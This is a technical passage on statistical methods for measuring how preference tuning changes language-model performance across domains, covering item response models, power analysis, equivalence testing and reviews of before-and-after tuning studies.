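| Item difficulty | Before tuning | After tuning | Weaker untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
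| 1 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 12% |

The tuned model now has the same success rates as the weaker untuned model. Matching on mathematics pairs the two and finds no DIF on any item, even though tuning caused a large loss. The algebra is the same shift as in Wallin and Huang's anchor example:

θ − (b + 1) = (θ − 1) − b

When every mathematics item shifts by the same amount, mathematics responses alone cannot distinguish harder items from a less able model.

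Now suppose mathematics is one of eight equally large domains, and the analyst matches on all of them. The average change is −1/8 = −0.125 logits, which counts as a small loss of general ability. Each mathematics item then appears 0.875 logits harder than expected, and every other item 0.125 logits easier. The domain effect, as defined earlier, is therefore −0.875 logits.

If tuning instead made the three mathematics items harder by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 logits, matching on mathematics ability would absorb the average loss of 1 logit and leave item differences of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. DIF within a domain therefore measures how much the tuning effect varies from item to item, while the average effect appears as a change in ability in that domain.

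The two explanations for the HarmBench result overlap, because mixing abilities could have caused the flags only if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have different strengths. By Ackerman and Ma's conditions, a mixture of abilities causes DIF only if the groups differ in at least one of them after matching. When models are matched within item type, that difference counts as one of ability instead of DIF. Comparing the average abilities of the two developers' models on each item type would show how large it is.

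An analyst can also repeat the dimensionality checks on the untuned models alone to see whether the second ability existed before tuning. If writing and mathematics are already separate abilities in those models, tuning may have raised one more than the other. If the two separate only when the tuned models are added, tuning probably created the separation. Both are real domain effects, unless the second ability is a nuisance such as following a layout.

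### How many abilities do safety benchmarks measure?

Two larger studies give different answers. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, covers 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark measured, it identified two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. It predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for predictions based on each model's average score on the benchmark.

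Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 of their 192 models that had complete scores. They first estimated one ability per benchmark, then looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

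Their criteria gave different numbers of abilities. In a separate analysis of single items, adding a second ability improved the held-out log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, while BIC was best with two. They consider at least two abilities well established and the third less certain.

The number of abilities an analysis finds depends on its items and models, so these findings are compatible. BenchMIRT included six reasoning benchmarks, which made the difference between reasoning and safety prominent. An analysis of safety benchmarks alone can reveal finer distinctions within safety. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's standard and contextual items depended mainly on safety, while its copyright items depended more on general reasoning. This supports the HarmBench audit's finding that copyright is the most distinct type, though the two studies may share some models.

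A benchmark's label can differ from the ability it mainly measures. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with BenchMIRT's estimate of reasoning ability and at only −0.06 with its estimate of safety ability. A tuned model could therefore improve on BBQ because it reasons better.

Combining benchmarks can also cancel out an effect. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Tuning that makes a model refuse more of everything would raise its HarmBench score and lower its OR-Bench-Hard score, so the total might hardly change. Matching models on that total would then show harmful requests becoming easier and harmless ones harder. This pattern would be real, but it would come from a single change in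 refusal strictness rather than two separate domain effects.

BenchMIRT placed all its reasoning benchmarks, including MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval, on one dimension. This result describes differences among 100 models released by March 2025. It doesn't show that preference tuning would change mathematical ability and instruction following equally.

Estimating several abilities also takes more data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that a multidimensional model predicted about as well as a one-ability 2PL with 16 calibration items, and better on every task with 128. Separate ability estimates for MT-Bench's small categories would therefore be very imprecise.

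### Choosing the matching score

To find out whether tuning affected one domain more than others, an analyst should match on a global score that weights every domain equally. Matching on the tested domain alone would hide the effect. The analyst can also leave the tested domain out of the score. In the example above, this gives the full mathematics loss of 1 logit instead of 0.875, measured relative to the other seven domains.

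To find out whether one item is unusual for its domain, the analyst should match within the domain. Doing both is worthwhile whenever global matching flags several items in one domain:

| Global matching | Within-domain matching | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Many flags in one domain | Few or none | The domain's items changed together |
| A few flags | The same flags | Those items are unusual |
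| No flag on an item | A flag on that item | The item did not share its domain's change |
| No flags | No flags | No detectable difference with this sample |

A modest domain effect shared by 50 items can be clear in their average even if no single item passes a strict cutoff for being flagged. The analyst should therefore report the change in each domain's ability alongside the flags.

If the tuned and untuned groups contain unrelated models, an existing advantage in mathematics can look like an effect of tuning even after matching on overall ability. Matching on mathematical ability as well would remove that advantage, but it would also remove the effect of tuning on mathematics, so matched pairs are still the better solution.

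With enough data, a single model can estimate both changes in ability and shifts in item difficulty. *Joint Assessment of the Differential Item Functioning and Latent Trait Dimensionality* (2012) combines several abilities with shifts in item difficulty between groups. For a tuning study, the analyst can require the item shifts to average zero within each domain. Changes in ability then show the effect of tuning on each domain, and the item shifts show how much that effect varies among the items in the domain.

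## Estimating a domain effect and planning the sample

Tests on single items show which questions tuning made easier or harder than expected. A hierarchical model treats each item as one member of a domain, so it can estimate two things these tests cannot: how much more tuning helped mathematics than other subjects, and whether that difference would hold for other mathematics questions.

### The hierarchical model

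For matched pair m and item i in domain d, the model is

logit P(pass) = θ_m − b_i + t(δ + γ_d + u_i)

- θ_m is the ability of the untuned checkpoint.
- b_i is the item's difficulty.
- t is 0 before tuning and 1 after.
- δ is the average gain over all domains.
- γ_d is the domain effect. The domain effects sum to zero.
- u_i is the item's own deviation from its domain's gain. These deviations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, the item-to-item variation.

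Suppose an untuned model has an ability of 0 and a writing item has a difficulty of 0.5, so the model passes it 38% of the time. Tuning adds 0.8 logits if the average gain is 0.6, the domain effect for writing is 0.4 and the item's own deviation is −0.2. The pass rate then rises to 57%.

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, fitted models of this kind to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials, mostly in education, economics and health. They point out that u_i is the same quantity as uniform DIF caused by the treatment, but they do not regard it as a fault in the test, since a course on fractions should help most with questions about fractions.

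Training runs differ as well as items, which calls for two more terms:

logit P(pass) = θ_m − b_i + t(δ + γ_d + u_i + v_m + w_md)

The term v_m is the difference between the pair's overall gain and the average, and it cancels when the analyst compares domains within a pair. The last term, w_md, is the pair's own departure in domain d, and it does not cancel. Its standard deviation, ω, measures how much the domain effect varies between training runs. With only one pair, the analyst cannot separate w_md from γ_d, so the result describes that run and not preference tuning in general.

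Leaving out v_m can distort even the average gain. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated a treatment that raised everyone's hidden trait by exactly 2, and a hierarchical item response model recovered that effect. When the effect varied between people, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the same model gave substantially biased estimates because it assumed a constant effect.

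### What the data can identify

Suppose tuning raises performance by 1.0 logit in writing, 0.6 in the humanities and 0.2 in mathematics. An analyst can describe these gains in several ways:

| Convention | General gain | Writing | Humanities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects sum to zero | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics as baseline | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Writing as baseline | 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

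All three rows predict the same responses, just as different choices of anchor items do. The data determine the total gain in each domain and the gap of 0.8 between writing and mathematics. They therefore identify domain effects only as differences between domains, and the sum-to-zero rule is a convention for reporting them. Statistical software often uses one domain as the baseline by default, so the analyst has to check which convention produced a coefficient.

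### Shrinkage

An item with few responses can appear to have an enormous tuning effect by luck. The hierarchical model pulls each item's estimated deviation towards zero by a factor of

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of that item's deviation. If τ and SE are both 0.8, the factor is one half, so a raw deviation of 2 logits becomes 1. With enough extra models to halve the standard error, the factor rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 1.6.

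The model also accounts for estimation error when estimating τ. In the example, the raw item deviations would have a standard deviation of about 1.13, well above the true value of 0.8, because they include this error.

The analyst can enter γ_d as an ordinary coefficient for each domain, which applies no shrinkage, or give the domain effects their own normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Shrinkage is sensible when ranking many categories, but eight domains are too few to estimate well how widely domain effects vary.

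### A worked case from medicine

Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) asked a question with the same structure in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*. They pooled 24 trials of these antidepressants, with 5,313 patients rated on 17 symptoms. Six of the symptoms, including depressed mood and guilt, form a subscale that corresponds to a domain. Researchers defined this subscale before SSRIs came to market.

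A model with the same effect on every symptom gave an average effect of −0.224 logits (negative means improvement), with a standard error of 0.027. Letting the effect vary between symptoms changed the average to −0.204 and almost doubled the standard error, to 0.052. The symptom effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average effect.

The team then added a subscale term. The drugs' effect was −0.376 on the six subscale symptoms and −0.111 on the other eleven, a difference of −0.265. If both groups count equally, the average effect is −0.24 and the domain effects are −0.13 for the six and +0.13 for the eleven. The subscale accounted for half the variance between symptoms.

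A domain effect measures the size of a difference but doesn't identify its cause. SSRIs can cause insomnia and loss of appetite, which the rating scale counts as symptoms of depression, so side effects may partly explain the weaker result on the eleven symptoms. Similarly, refusals or cut-off answers could lower one domain's gain in a tuning study.

### Comparing fits with and without domain effects

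To test whether the gains differ by domain, the analyst fits the model with and without γ_d. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the full model is

`pass ~ tuned * domain + (tuned | item) + (tuned | pair) + (tuned | pair:domain)`

The smaller model replaces `tuned * domain` with `tuned + domain`. The item term gives each question its own difficulty and tuning effect. The pair terms give each language model its own ability and gain, overall and within each domain. This specification extends two simpler formulas for treatment effects in *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025).

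Both fits must include the item-level tuning effects. Otherwise, chance differences between the questions in each category will look like domain effects, and with enough models they will nearly always be statistically significant.

The antidepressant study also shows why both fits should let domains differ in difficulty. Adding the subscale raised the log-likelihood by 7.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for two extra parameters. But one of those parameters only let the six symptoms be more common than the others, so part of the improvement is unrelated to the drugs.

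AIC and BIC also gave conflicting results for the subscale. Including it lowered AIC by 11, which is an improvement, but raised BIC by 9. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, which was taken as the 132,326 rows of the reshaped data. But the evidence about a difference between groups of symptoms comes from just 17 symptoms, and with a sample size of 17, including the subscale would have lowered BIC by about 9. A tuning study with millions of responses and eighty questions would have the same problem. For the same reason, a t-distribution based on the number of items is safer than the normal distribution for a single domain effect.

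Held-out prediction can also help if the analyst holds out whole items and checks whether γ_d improves predictions of the gain on them. Holding out scattered responses is a weak test, because the remaining responses to an item already reveal its own tuning effect.

### Domain or difficulty?

Logits remove the distortion from floors and ceilings, but tuning may still help more on easy questions than on hard ones. Suppose the gain falls by 0.2 logits for each logit of difficulty in every subject. If the mathematics questions are 2 logits harder than average, the estimated domain effect for mathematics will be −0.4, even though mathematics questions gain as much as equally hard writing questions.

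One remedy is to estimate difficulties from a separate panel of models and add an interaction between tuning and difficulty. If the domain effect for mathematics then disappears, difficulty is the better explanation. This only works if the domains overlap in difficulty. If every mathematics question is harder than every writing question, the data can't separate the effect of domain from the effect of difficulty.

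In the antidepressant study, a symptom's subscale explained the drugs' effect on it better than its frequency did. Common symptoms at first seemed to improve more, with a correlation of about −0.5 between a symptom's frequency and the drugs' effect on it. After Gilbert and colleagues included the subscale, the correlation was close to zero.

### Tests on bundles of items

The classical alternative is to test a bundle, a group of items that the analyst chooses in advance. SIBTEST, which Shealy and Stout introduced in 1993, matches the two groups on their scores on other items. It compares the groups' average bundle scores at each matching score, corrects for error in the matching score, and averages the differences.

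For example, in the weakest band, tuned models might pass an average of 3.4 of ten writing items and untuned models 3.0. The averages might be 5.6 and 5.0 in the middle band, and 8.3 and 7.8 in the strongest. If the bands count equally, the effect for the bundle is half an item in favour of tuned models.

SIBTEST is simple and does not require a fitted item response curve, but it estimates the effect in score points. It also treats the items as fixed, so its standard error does not include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Separate tests of writing and mathematics would not directly test whether the two effects differ. The hierarchical model tests this difference directly and also estimates how much the effect varies within each bundle.

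### The limit set by the number of items

If the ten mathematics questions stand for mathematics in general, another ten would have given a different average gain. Gilbert and colleagues use a formula from generalizability theory that adds this uncertainty to the usual standard error:

SE² = SE²(constant effect) + τ² / n

where n is the number of items. It reproduces the change in the antidepressant study almost exactly, since √(0.027² + 0.034/17) is 0.052.

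With τ = 0.8 and ten items, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.8/√10 = 0.25 logits for a domain's average shift. The 95% interval is at least ±0.5, however many models the analyst tests. (The domain effect itself does slightly better, at 0.24, if it is measured against the average of eight equal domains.)

The τ of 0.8 is an assumption. Using the τ of 0.18 for antidepressants would lower the limit to 0.06 logits. In the study of translated mathematics problems described earlier, difficulties shifted by an average of 1.14 logits, or a standard deviation of about 1.4, including estimation error. A τ that large would raise the limit to 0.44 logits. A pilot study with the same kind of tuning is the best source for τ.

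For matched pairs, a rough formula for the whole standard error is

SE² = τ²/n + ω²/M + 8/(nMK)

where M is the number of independent pairs and K is the number of answers each checkpoint gives per item. The 8 applies when pass rates are near 50%, and harder or easier items need a larger number. The table uses τ = 0.8, ω = 0.3 and one answer per item. Power is the chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 logits relative to a known average, at the 5% level.

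| Items in the domain | Model pairs | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.39 | 25% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.29 | 40% |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.25 | 51% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.21 | 65% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.15 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.15 | 90% |

With ten items, the power to detect an effect of half a logit is only 50%, even with unlimited models. A Bonferroni correction for eight domains would lower the power in the last row from 90% to about 70%.

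Ignoring variation in item effects can make standard errors much too small. In simulations for the antidepressant study, standard errors from the constant-effect model were about half their true size when item effects varied most (τ = 0.4). In *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, with the same τ, they were between 85% and 96% of the true size. Both results fit the formula, in which item variation matters most when the other errors are small, as they are in a short test with many respondents. Matched pairs remove much of the noise from differences in ability, so a tuning study with many pairs is likely to be closer to the antidepressant simulations.

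For a published result that gives only an effect and its standard error, the same formula can be turned round to find the τ at which the result would lose significance:

critical τ = √( n × [ (effect/1.96)² − SE² ] )

A gain of 0.5 logits with a standard error of 0.15 on ten items has a critical τ of 0.65. If τ could plausibly be 0.8, this result is not enough to conclude that the wider domain improved.

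### When the items are the whole question

As with raw scores, the limit doesn't apply if the claim is only about these ten questions, as it would be for a developer's fixed acceptance test, because the τ²/n term drops out. With ten items, ten pairs and five answers per item, the standard error is 0.16 for the fixed test and 0.30 for the wider domain.

Most people who read that a model improved at mathematics take the second meaning, so the larger standard error is the right default. It accounts only for the chance variation from drawing questions at random from all of mathematics, and benchmark authors rarely choose questions that way. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) argues that benchmarks rely on their items being representative, and that no set of items, however large, can be proved to represent everything it is meant to measure. If all ten questions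 are competition algebra, the confidence interval won't account for the difference between algebra and geometry.

Tuning can also make some questions harder in a domain where it helps on average. With an average gain of 0.5 logits and τ = 0.8, about 27% of the domain's questions would become harder. A 95% prediction interval for a new question would run from −1.1 to 2.1 logits, even if the analyst knew the average and τ exactly. For the antidepressants, the corresponding interval ran from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs could plausibly worsen some symptom outside the rating scale.

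### Dependence among related models

M in the formula is the number of independent pairs. Suppose a study has 24 pairs, four from each of six families, and domain effects within a family correlate at 0.6. The earlier formula for rewritten questions gives a variance 2.8 times that of independent pairs, so the 24 pairs give about as much precision as nine independent ones.

Botter's *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026) sets out eight open problems in benchmark psychometrics. Stewart and colleagues, whose team includes Botter, cite three of them as limits on their HarmBench audit. Two concern whether item parameters can be recovered when some scores are rare and the models are related. Good predictions alone do not show that they can. The third concerns comparisons between small groups of related models, where it is unclear whether the item estimates for each group,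 the choice of anchors and the stated uncertainty are adequate. Stewart and colleagues chose simpler methods for this reason, but they acknowledge that these have the same problems. Their minimum of eight models per developer was a practical rule, not based on a study.

The hierarchical model is not exempt either. A term for each family helps if there are enough families to estimate it. Another approach is to resample families:

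1. Draw as many families as the study contains, with replacement.
2. Include every pair from each chosen family. If a family comes up twice, include it twice and give each copy a new label.
3. Refit the model and record the domain effects.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the recorded values.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) used this method with 16 families of datasets and 10,000 resamples. It also refitted its model six times, leaving out one family of algorithms each time, which shows whether the result depends on any one family.

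In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), intervals that accounted for the grouping of conversations were about 1.5 times as wide as those that assumed independence. The main finding, stated in the title, also suggests that models from different families may resemble each other if they share a tuning recipe. Takayama and Shimizu warn that clustering does not remove dependence between clusters. Two families trained on the same preference data could share a domain effect, so the analyst may have to group them.

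Resampling is unreliable with few groups. Six families allow only 462 different resamples, so 10,000 draws add little. A simple alternative is to calculate one domain effect per family and apply a t-test to the six values, multiplying the standard error of their mean by 2.57 for the 95% interval.

Rare outcomes can also make significance tests disagree. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items to check an interaction in how often models gave harmful answers. The ordinary p-value was 0.025 and the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction. Some resamples had almost no harmful answers, which made the standard errors unstable. The study kept 0.025 as its main result. That may be reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the test were chosen before either p-value was computed.

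Items need similar treatment when they share a source. *Omni2Web* (2026) has 918 tasks from 129 webpages and resamples the webpages. It uses the same draw for every model and condition, which preserves the paired comparisons. A tuning study should likewise use each draw of items for both checkpoints.

### Concluding that there is no domain effect

An equivalence test can show that tuning helped two domains about equally. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small study will often miss a large effect. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest domain effect that would be too small to matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tests whether the effect is above the negative margin and below the positive one, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. One published study of DPO has used this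 method.

With a margin of 0.3 logits, the result could be any of the following:

| 90% interval for the domain effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.2 | No domain effect large enough to matter |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Probably a real effect, but too small to matter |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | A domain effect that matters |
| −0.2 to 0.6 | Undecided |

A margin of 0.3 logits is about 7 percentage points for a question with a 50% pass rate and 2 points for one at 90%. Whether that is small depends on how the model is used.

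Showing equivalence requires many items. With τ = 0.8, the 90% interval is at least ±1.645 × 0.8/√n, so it fits inside ±0.3 only with 20 or more items, even with unlimited models and an estimate of exactly zero. (The minimum is 17 if the effect is measured against the average of eight equal domains.) An 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero takes about 61 items. MT-Bench's ten-question categories are therefore too small to show equivalence at this margin unless τ is much smaller.

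It is even harder to show that tuning was uniform, because every domain has to pass its test. If each of eight domains has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are roughly independent, all eight will pass only about 17% of the time.

The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the language-modelling loss of five network designs with a margin of 0.03 and found all ten pairs equivalent. For one pair, the interval reached −0.030, the edge of the margin, so a slightly narrower margin would have changed that pair's result. The margin therefore needs to be justified and recorded, with a date, before the analysis.

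### A simulation for planning the study

The formulas above assume items of middling difficulty and a model that fits without trouble. Gilbert and colleagues cite simulations that suggest a minimum of about 500 respondents and 20 items for the hierarchical model. Tuning studies usually have far fewer model pairs, so the analyst should simulate the planned design before paying for any answers:

1. Set the number of families, pairs per family, domains, items per domain and answers per item.
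2. Choose realistic abilities and difficulties from a pilot study or a public response matrix. Give each domain its own spread of difficulties.
3. Choose values for δ, τ, ω and the similarity within families. Set one domain effect to the smallest size worth detecting, such as 0.5 logits, and spread the opposite amount over the other domains.
4. Draw new item deviations and pair effects, then generate passes and fails.
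5. Run the full planned analysis, including any rules for dropping items and correcting for several tests.
6. Record whether it detects the effect, whether the interval contains the true value and whether the fit converges.
7. Repeat at least 1,000 times. An estimated power of 80% then has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.
8. Repeat with all domain effects at zero. False alarms should occur about 5% of the time, and the same runs show the power of the equivalence test.

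If the claim is about a wider domain, step 4 must draw new items each time. Reusing one set of item deviations would leave out the uncertainty that τ represents.

The analyst can then try τ at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and vary the numbers of items and pairs separately, as Takayama and Shimizu did for items and respondents in their simulations. Using the same random numbers under each condition makes the comparisons less noisy. If power barely rises with more pairs, the money should go on more items. If the model often fails to converge, a simpler one with one average gain per family and domain may work better.

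### Reporting checklist

*Conclusion*, the last chapter of AIMS's textbook, offers a general checklist for designing evaluations. A report on domain effects should include at least the following:

- The matched pairs, their families and any preference data they share.
- The number of independent items in each domain, and how many every model passed or failed.
- Whether the claim concerns these items or a wider domain.
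- The average gain, every domain effect with its interval, and the rule that fixes their sum.
- The estimates of τ and ω. A test of τ = 0 needs its usual p-value halved, because a standard deviation can't be negative.
- The fit with and without domain effects, and with an interaction between tuning and difficulty.
- The results with each family left out in turn.
- The equivalence margin, the reason for it and the domains that remain undecided.
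- The simulated power and false-alarm rate for the design.
- The item-level responses and the code, so that others can try a different model.

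## What comparisons of tuned and untuned models show so far

The largest published comparisons are between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so they mix the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning. A few smaller experiments compare one model just before and just after preference tuning. These are better evidence about preference tuning, but their results differ on which abilities it improves.

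### Instruction tuning across a hundred skills

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used a cognitive diagnosis model, a relative of multidimensional IRT in which the analyst fixes in advance which skills each item requires. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for 9,523 questions from MATH, IFEval, GPQA and two reasoning benchmarks, BBH and MuSR. A clustering program merged the resulting 13,276 labels into 100 skills. A neural network then learned from the answers of 3,811 models to predict

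P(pass) = σ( f( α(θ − d) ⊙ q ) )

- θ is a list of the language model's mastery of each skill, from 0 to 1.
- d is the item's difficulty on each skill, and α is its discrimination.
- q is a list of ones and zeros that marks the skills the item requires. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the other skills drop out.
- f is a network in which higher mastery can never lower the predicted chance of success.

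On average over the 81 pairs, mastery after tuning was more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. Chance could produce many small differences in both directions, so these counts are weak evidence of an uneven effect. Fourteen differences were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 skills. Eleven were gains, mostly in instruction following, and the three losses were at most 0.06.

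Skills that come mainly from IFEval rose in every model family, by 0.126 on average. Skills that come mainly from MuSR fell in every family. Llama models had the broadest gains, while Qwen models hardly changed.

The gain on IFEval is the best supported of these results. The model estimates item difficulty separately, so harder questions in the other benchmarks are unlikely to explain the gain. But mastery is not measured in logits, and a rise of 0.1 in one skill may not be equivalent to a rise of 0.1 in another. The statistical tests also treat the 81 model pairs as independent, although many belong to the same model families.

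The hundred skills are probably not all separate abilities. Arda and colleagues checked whether mastery of a skill predicted accuracy on hidden items that require it. Once they accounted for each model's accuracy on 38 subtasks of the benchmarks, the average correlation between the two was only 0.021. Also, about a third of the skills have fewer than ten items. The results are safer to interpret as differences between benchmarks and their subtasks.

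The comparison is observational, as Arda and colleagues acknowledge, and it cannot isolate preference tuning. SFT may account for much of the IFEval gain. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), two models scored 72% and 68% on IFEval after SFT alone.

Prompting is another possible cause. The answers come from RouterEval, a public collection, so the researchers did not choose the prompts. In the earlier prompting study, a 33-point gap nearly vanished once the prompt contained worked examples. On *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, the base version of Ministral 3 14B scored below 8% and the instruct version about 30%, but the two had different prompts and output limits, which may explain some of the gap.

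The fall on MuSR may come from a change in which answer options a model tends to choose. Such a change could lower the score even if the model's reasoning stayed the same. Luo and colleagues also examined the tendency to choose certain options on this benchmark.

### Before and after the preference step

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) comes much closer to the matched design recommended earlier. Yuan ran a variant of DPO eight times from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B, with a different random seed each time. The variant divides the log-probability of each answer by the answer's length and adds a term that keeps the preferred answers likely. The checkpoints before and after tuning used the same chat template.

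Each of the three test tasks had 160 items about company filings. Models had to return a company's stock ticker, a section and a date in the extraction task, write a structured command in the tool-call task, and choose one of five labels for a query in the routing task.

| Task | Before | After | Change in points | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.2 |
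| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.4 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −2.2 |

Difficulty does not explain this pattern well, because the model started above 93% on all three tasks. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since routing fell with every seed. Yuan fixed the analysis plan before running six of the eight seeds, and the averages for those six were almost the same as for all eight.

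Percentage points understate the loss on tool calls. The error rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.25% to 4.77%, though Yuan describes the loss as small. In logits, it is almost two-thirds as large as the loss on routing, but this estimate is rough because the starting rate comes from only two wrong answers. Tool calls still lost more than extraction on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, because the range of the tool-call scores contains that of the extraction scores.

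The same ceiling affects the equivalence test (TOST). Yuan chose a margin of 5 points, and extraction passed. But a 5-point fall from 97.5% would triple the errors, a loss of about 1.15 logits. The 90% interval from resampling items runs from −1.8 to +0.9 points, or roughly −0.6 to +0.4 logits, so extraction would have failed with the 0.3-logit margin used as an example earlier.

Strict matching, a simpler scoring rule, would have made extraction accuracy look much lower than it was. Partway through training, it gave an average accuracy of 61.6%, but many of the failures were correct answers in a different form, such as "1" for "Item 1". Accuracy was 98.8% when Yuan accepted these answers. At the end of training, 9% of the answers still had a changed form.

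Format errors explain only part of the drop in routing accuracy. In the final checkpoints, 10.6% of answers were invalid, often because they used an invented label such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, and 25.8% were valid but wrong. Even if every invalid answer were counted as correct, accuracy would still have fallen by almost 20 points.

Results from one small model on three narrow tasks disprove the claim that preference tuning always affects every ability equally, but they can't establish which abilities usually decline. The eight seeds share a starting checkpoint and a set of preference data, so they repeat a single training setup. Even so, the drop on routing ranged from 17 to 45 points across seeds, which makes it risky to rely on a single training run.

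Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) provide a second before-and-after comparison in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, this time with reinforcement learning. They trained an SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B with two methods, RLOO and their own CFPO. RLOO compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. Like many such methods, it uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set limit in one update. CFPO replaces clipping with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They ran each method with and without the usual KL penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

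| Benchmark | SFT | RLOO | CFPO | RLOO, no KL | CFPO, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 | 44.1 | 54.2 |
| ARC | 52.5 | 38.2 | 43.2 | 37.4 | 43.1 |
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 43.5 | 54.2 | 40.8 | 53.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.9 | 53.6 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 68.3 | 78.9 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 63.1 |

RLOO lowered IFEval by 12.6 points. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the 95% margin for a difference is about ±6 points even if the two models' scores are treated as independent. The loss is therefore larger than the choice of prompts would plausibly produce. CFPO's 4-point loss is within that margin. IFEval, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores fell in all four runs, while MMLU scores barely changed.

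The gain in mathematics is less certain. RLOO raised the GSM8K score by 5 points with the KL penalty and lowered it by 8 points without the penalty. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to the penalty and how much to variation between runs.

WinoGrande has two options per question, so the RLOO-tuned model's score of 53.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It would be surprising if the model had lost nearly all its common sense but kept its general knowledge. Evaluators often score such tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed endings, so a change in how the model writes might lower the score without an equal loss of understanding.

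Longer answers may have contributed to the fall in IFEval scores, since they could break the length limits that some prompts set. During RLOO training, answers grew longer as the reward rose. The raw AlpacaEval win rate increased from 3.5% to 18.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 5.2% to 7.3%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the IFEval fall more generally to aggressive optimisation. Separate results for each type of instruction would help test the role of length.

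The overall MT-Bench score shows none of this. It rose from 7.84 to 7.90 with RLOO, a change far below Anand's noise floor of about 1 point.

### The make-up of the preference data

One might expect training mostly on coding preferences to improve coding most. Djuhera and colleagues tested five public preference datasets with the same DPO settings. TuluDPO and ORPO cover many tasks, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only code. The table gives the change from the SFT checkpoint in percentage points, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen-2.5-7B.

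| Preference data | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +9.3 / +7.8 | +3.3 / +5.6 | +7.9 / +10.0 |
| ORPO | +6.7 / +6.0 | +5.8 / +6.1 | −0.8 / +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.7 / +3.4 | +2.3 / +3.7 | −0.9 / +7.7 |
| HelpSteer | +1.2 / +3.6 | +0.7 / +0.6 | +1.5 / +2.1 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +12.8 / +11.9 | +0.2 / +1.0 | −2.6 / +3.0 |

The pure-code dataset produced the largest coding gain in both models and almost no gain in mathematics. Both coding gains exceed 11 points, the gap at which two typical models differ significantly on HumanEval in an unpaired comparison. With these three benchmarks as the domains, the domain effect for code is +0.41 logits in Llama and +0.42 in Qwen. This is the clearest evidence here that the subject of the preference data can cause uneven gains across domains.

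The side effects were less consistent. The code data lowered Llama's ARC score by 9.9 points and its HellaSwag score by 7.0, but both of Qwen's scores rose slightly. On IFEval, three of the five datasets lowered Llama's score and raised Qwen's. Llama's losses on IFEval were small enough to be noise, so they do not establish that the effect differs in direction between the two models.

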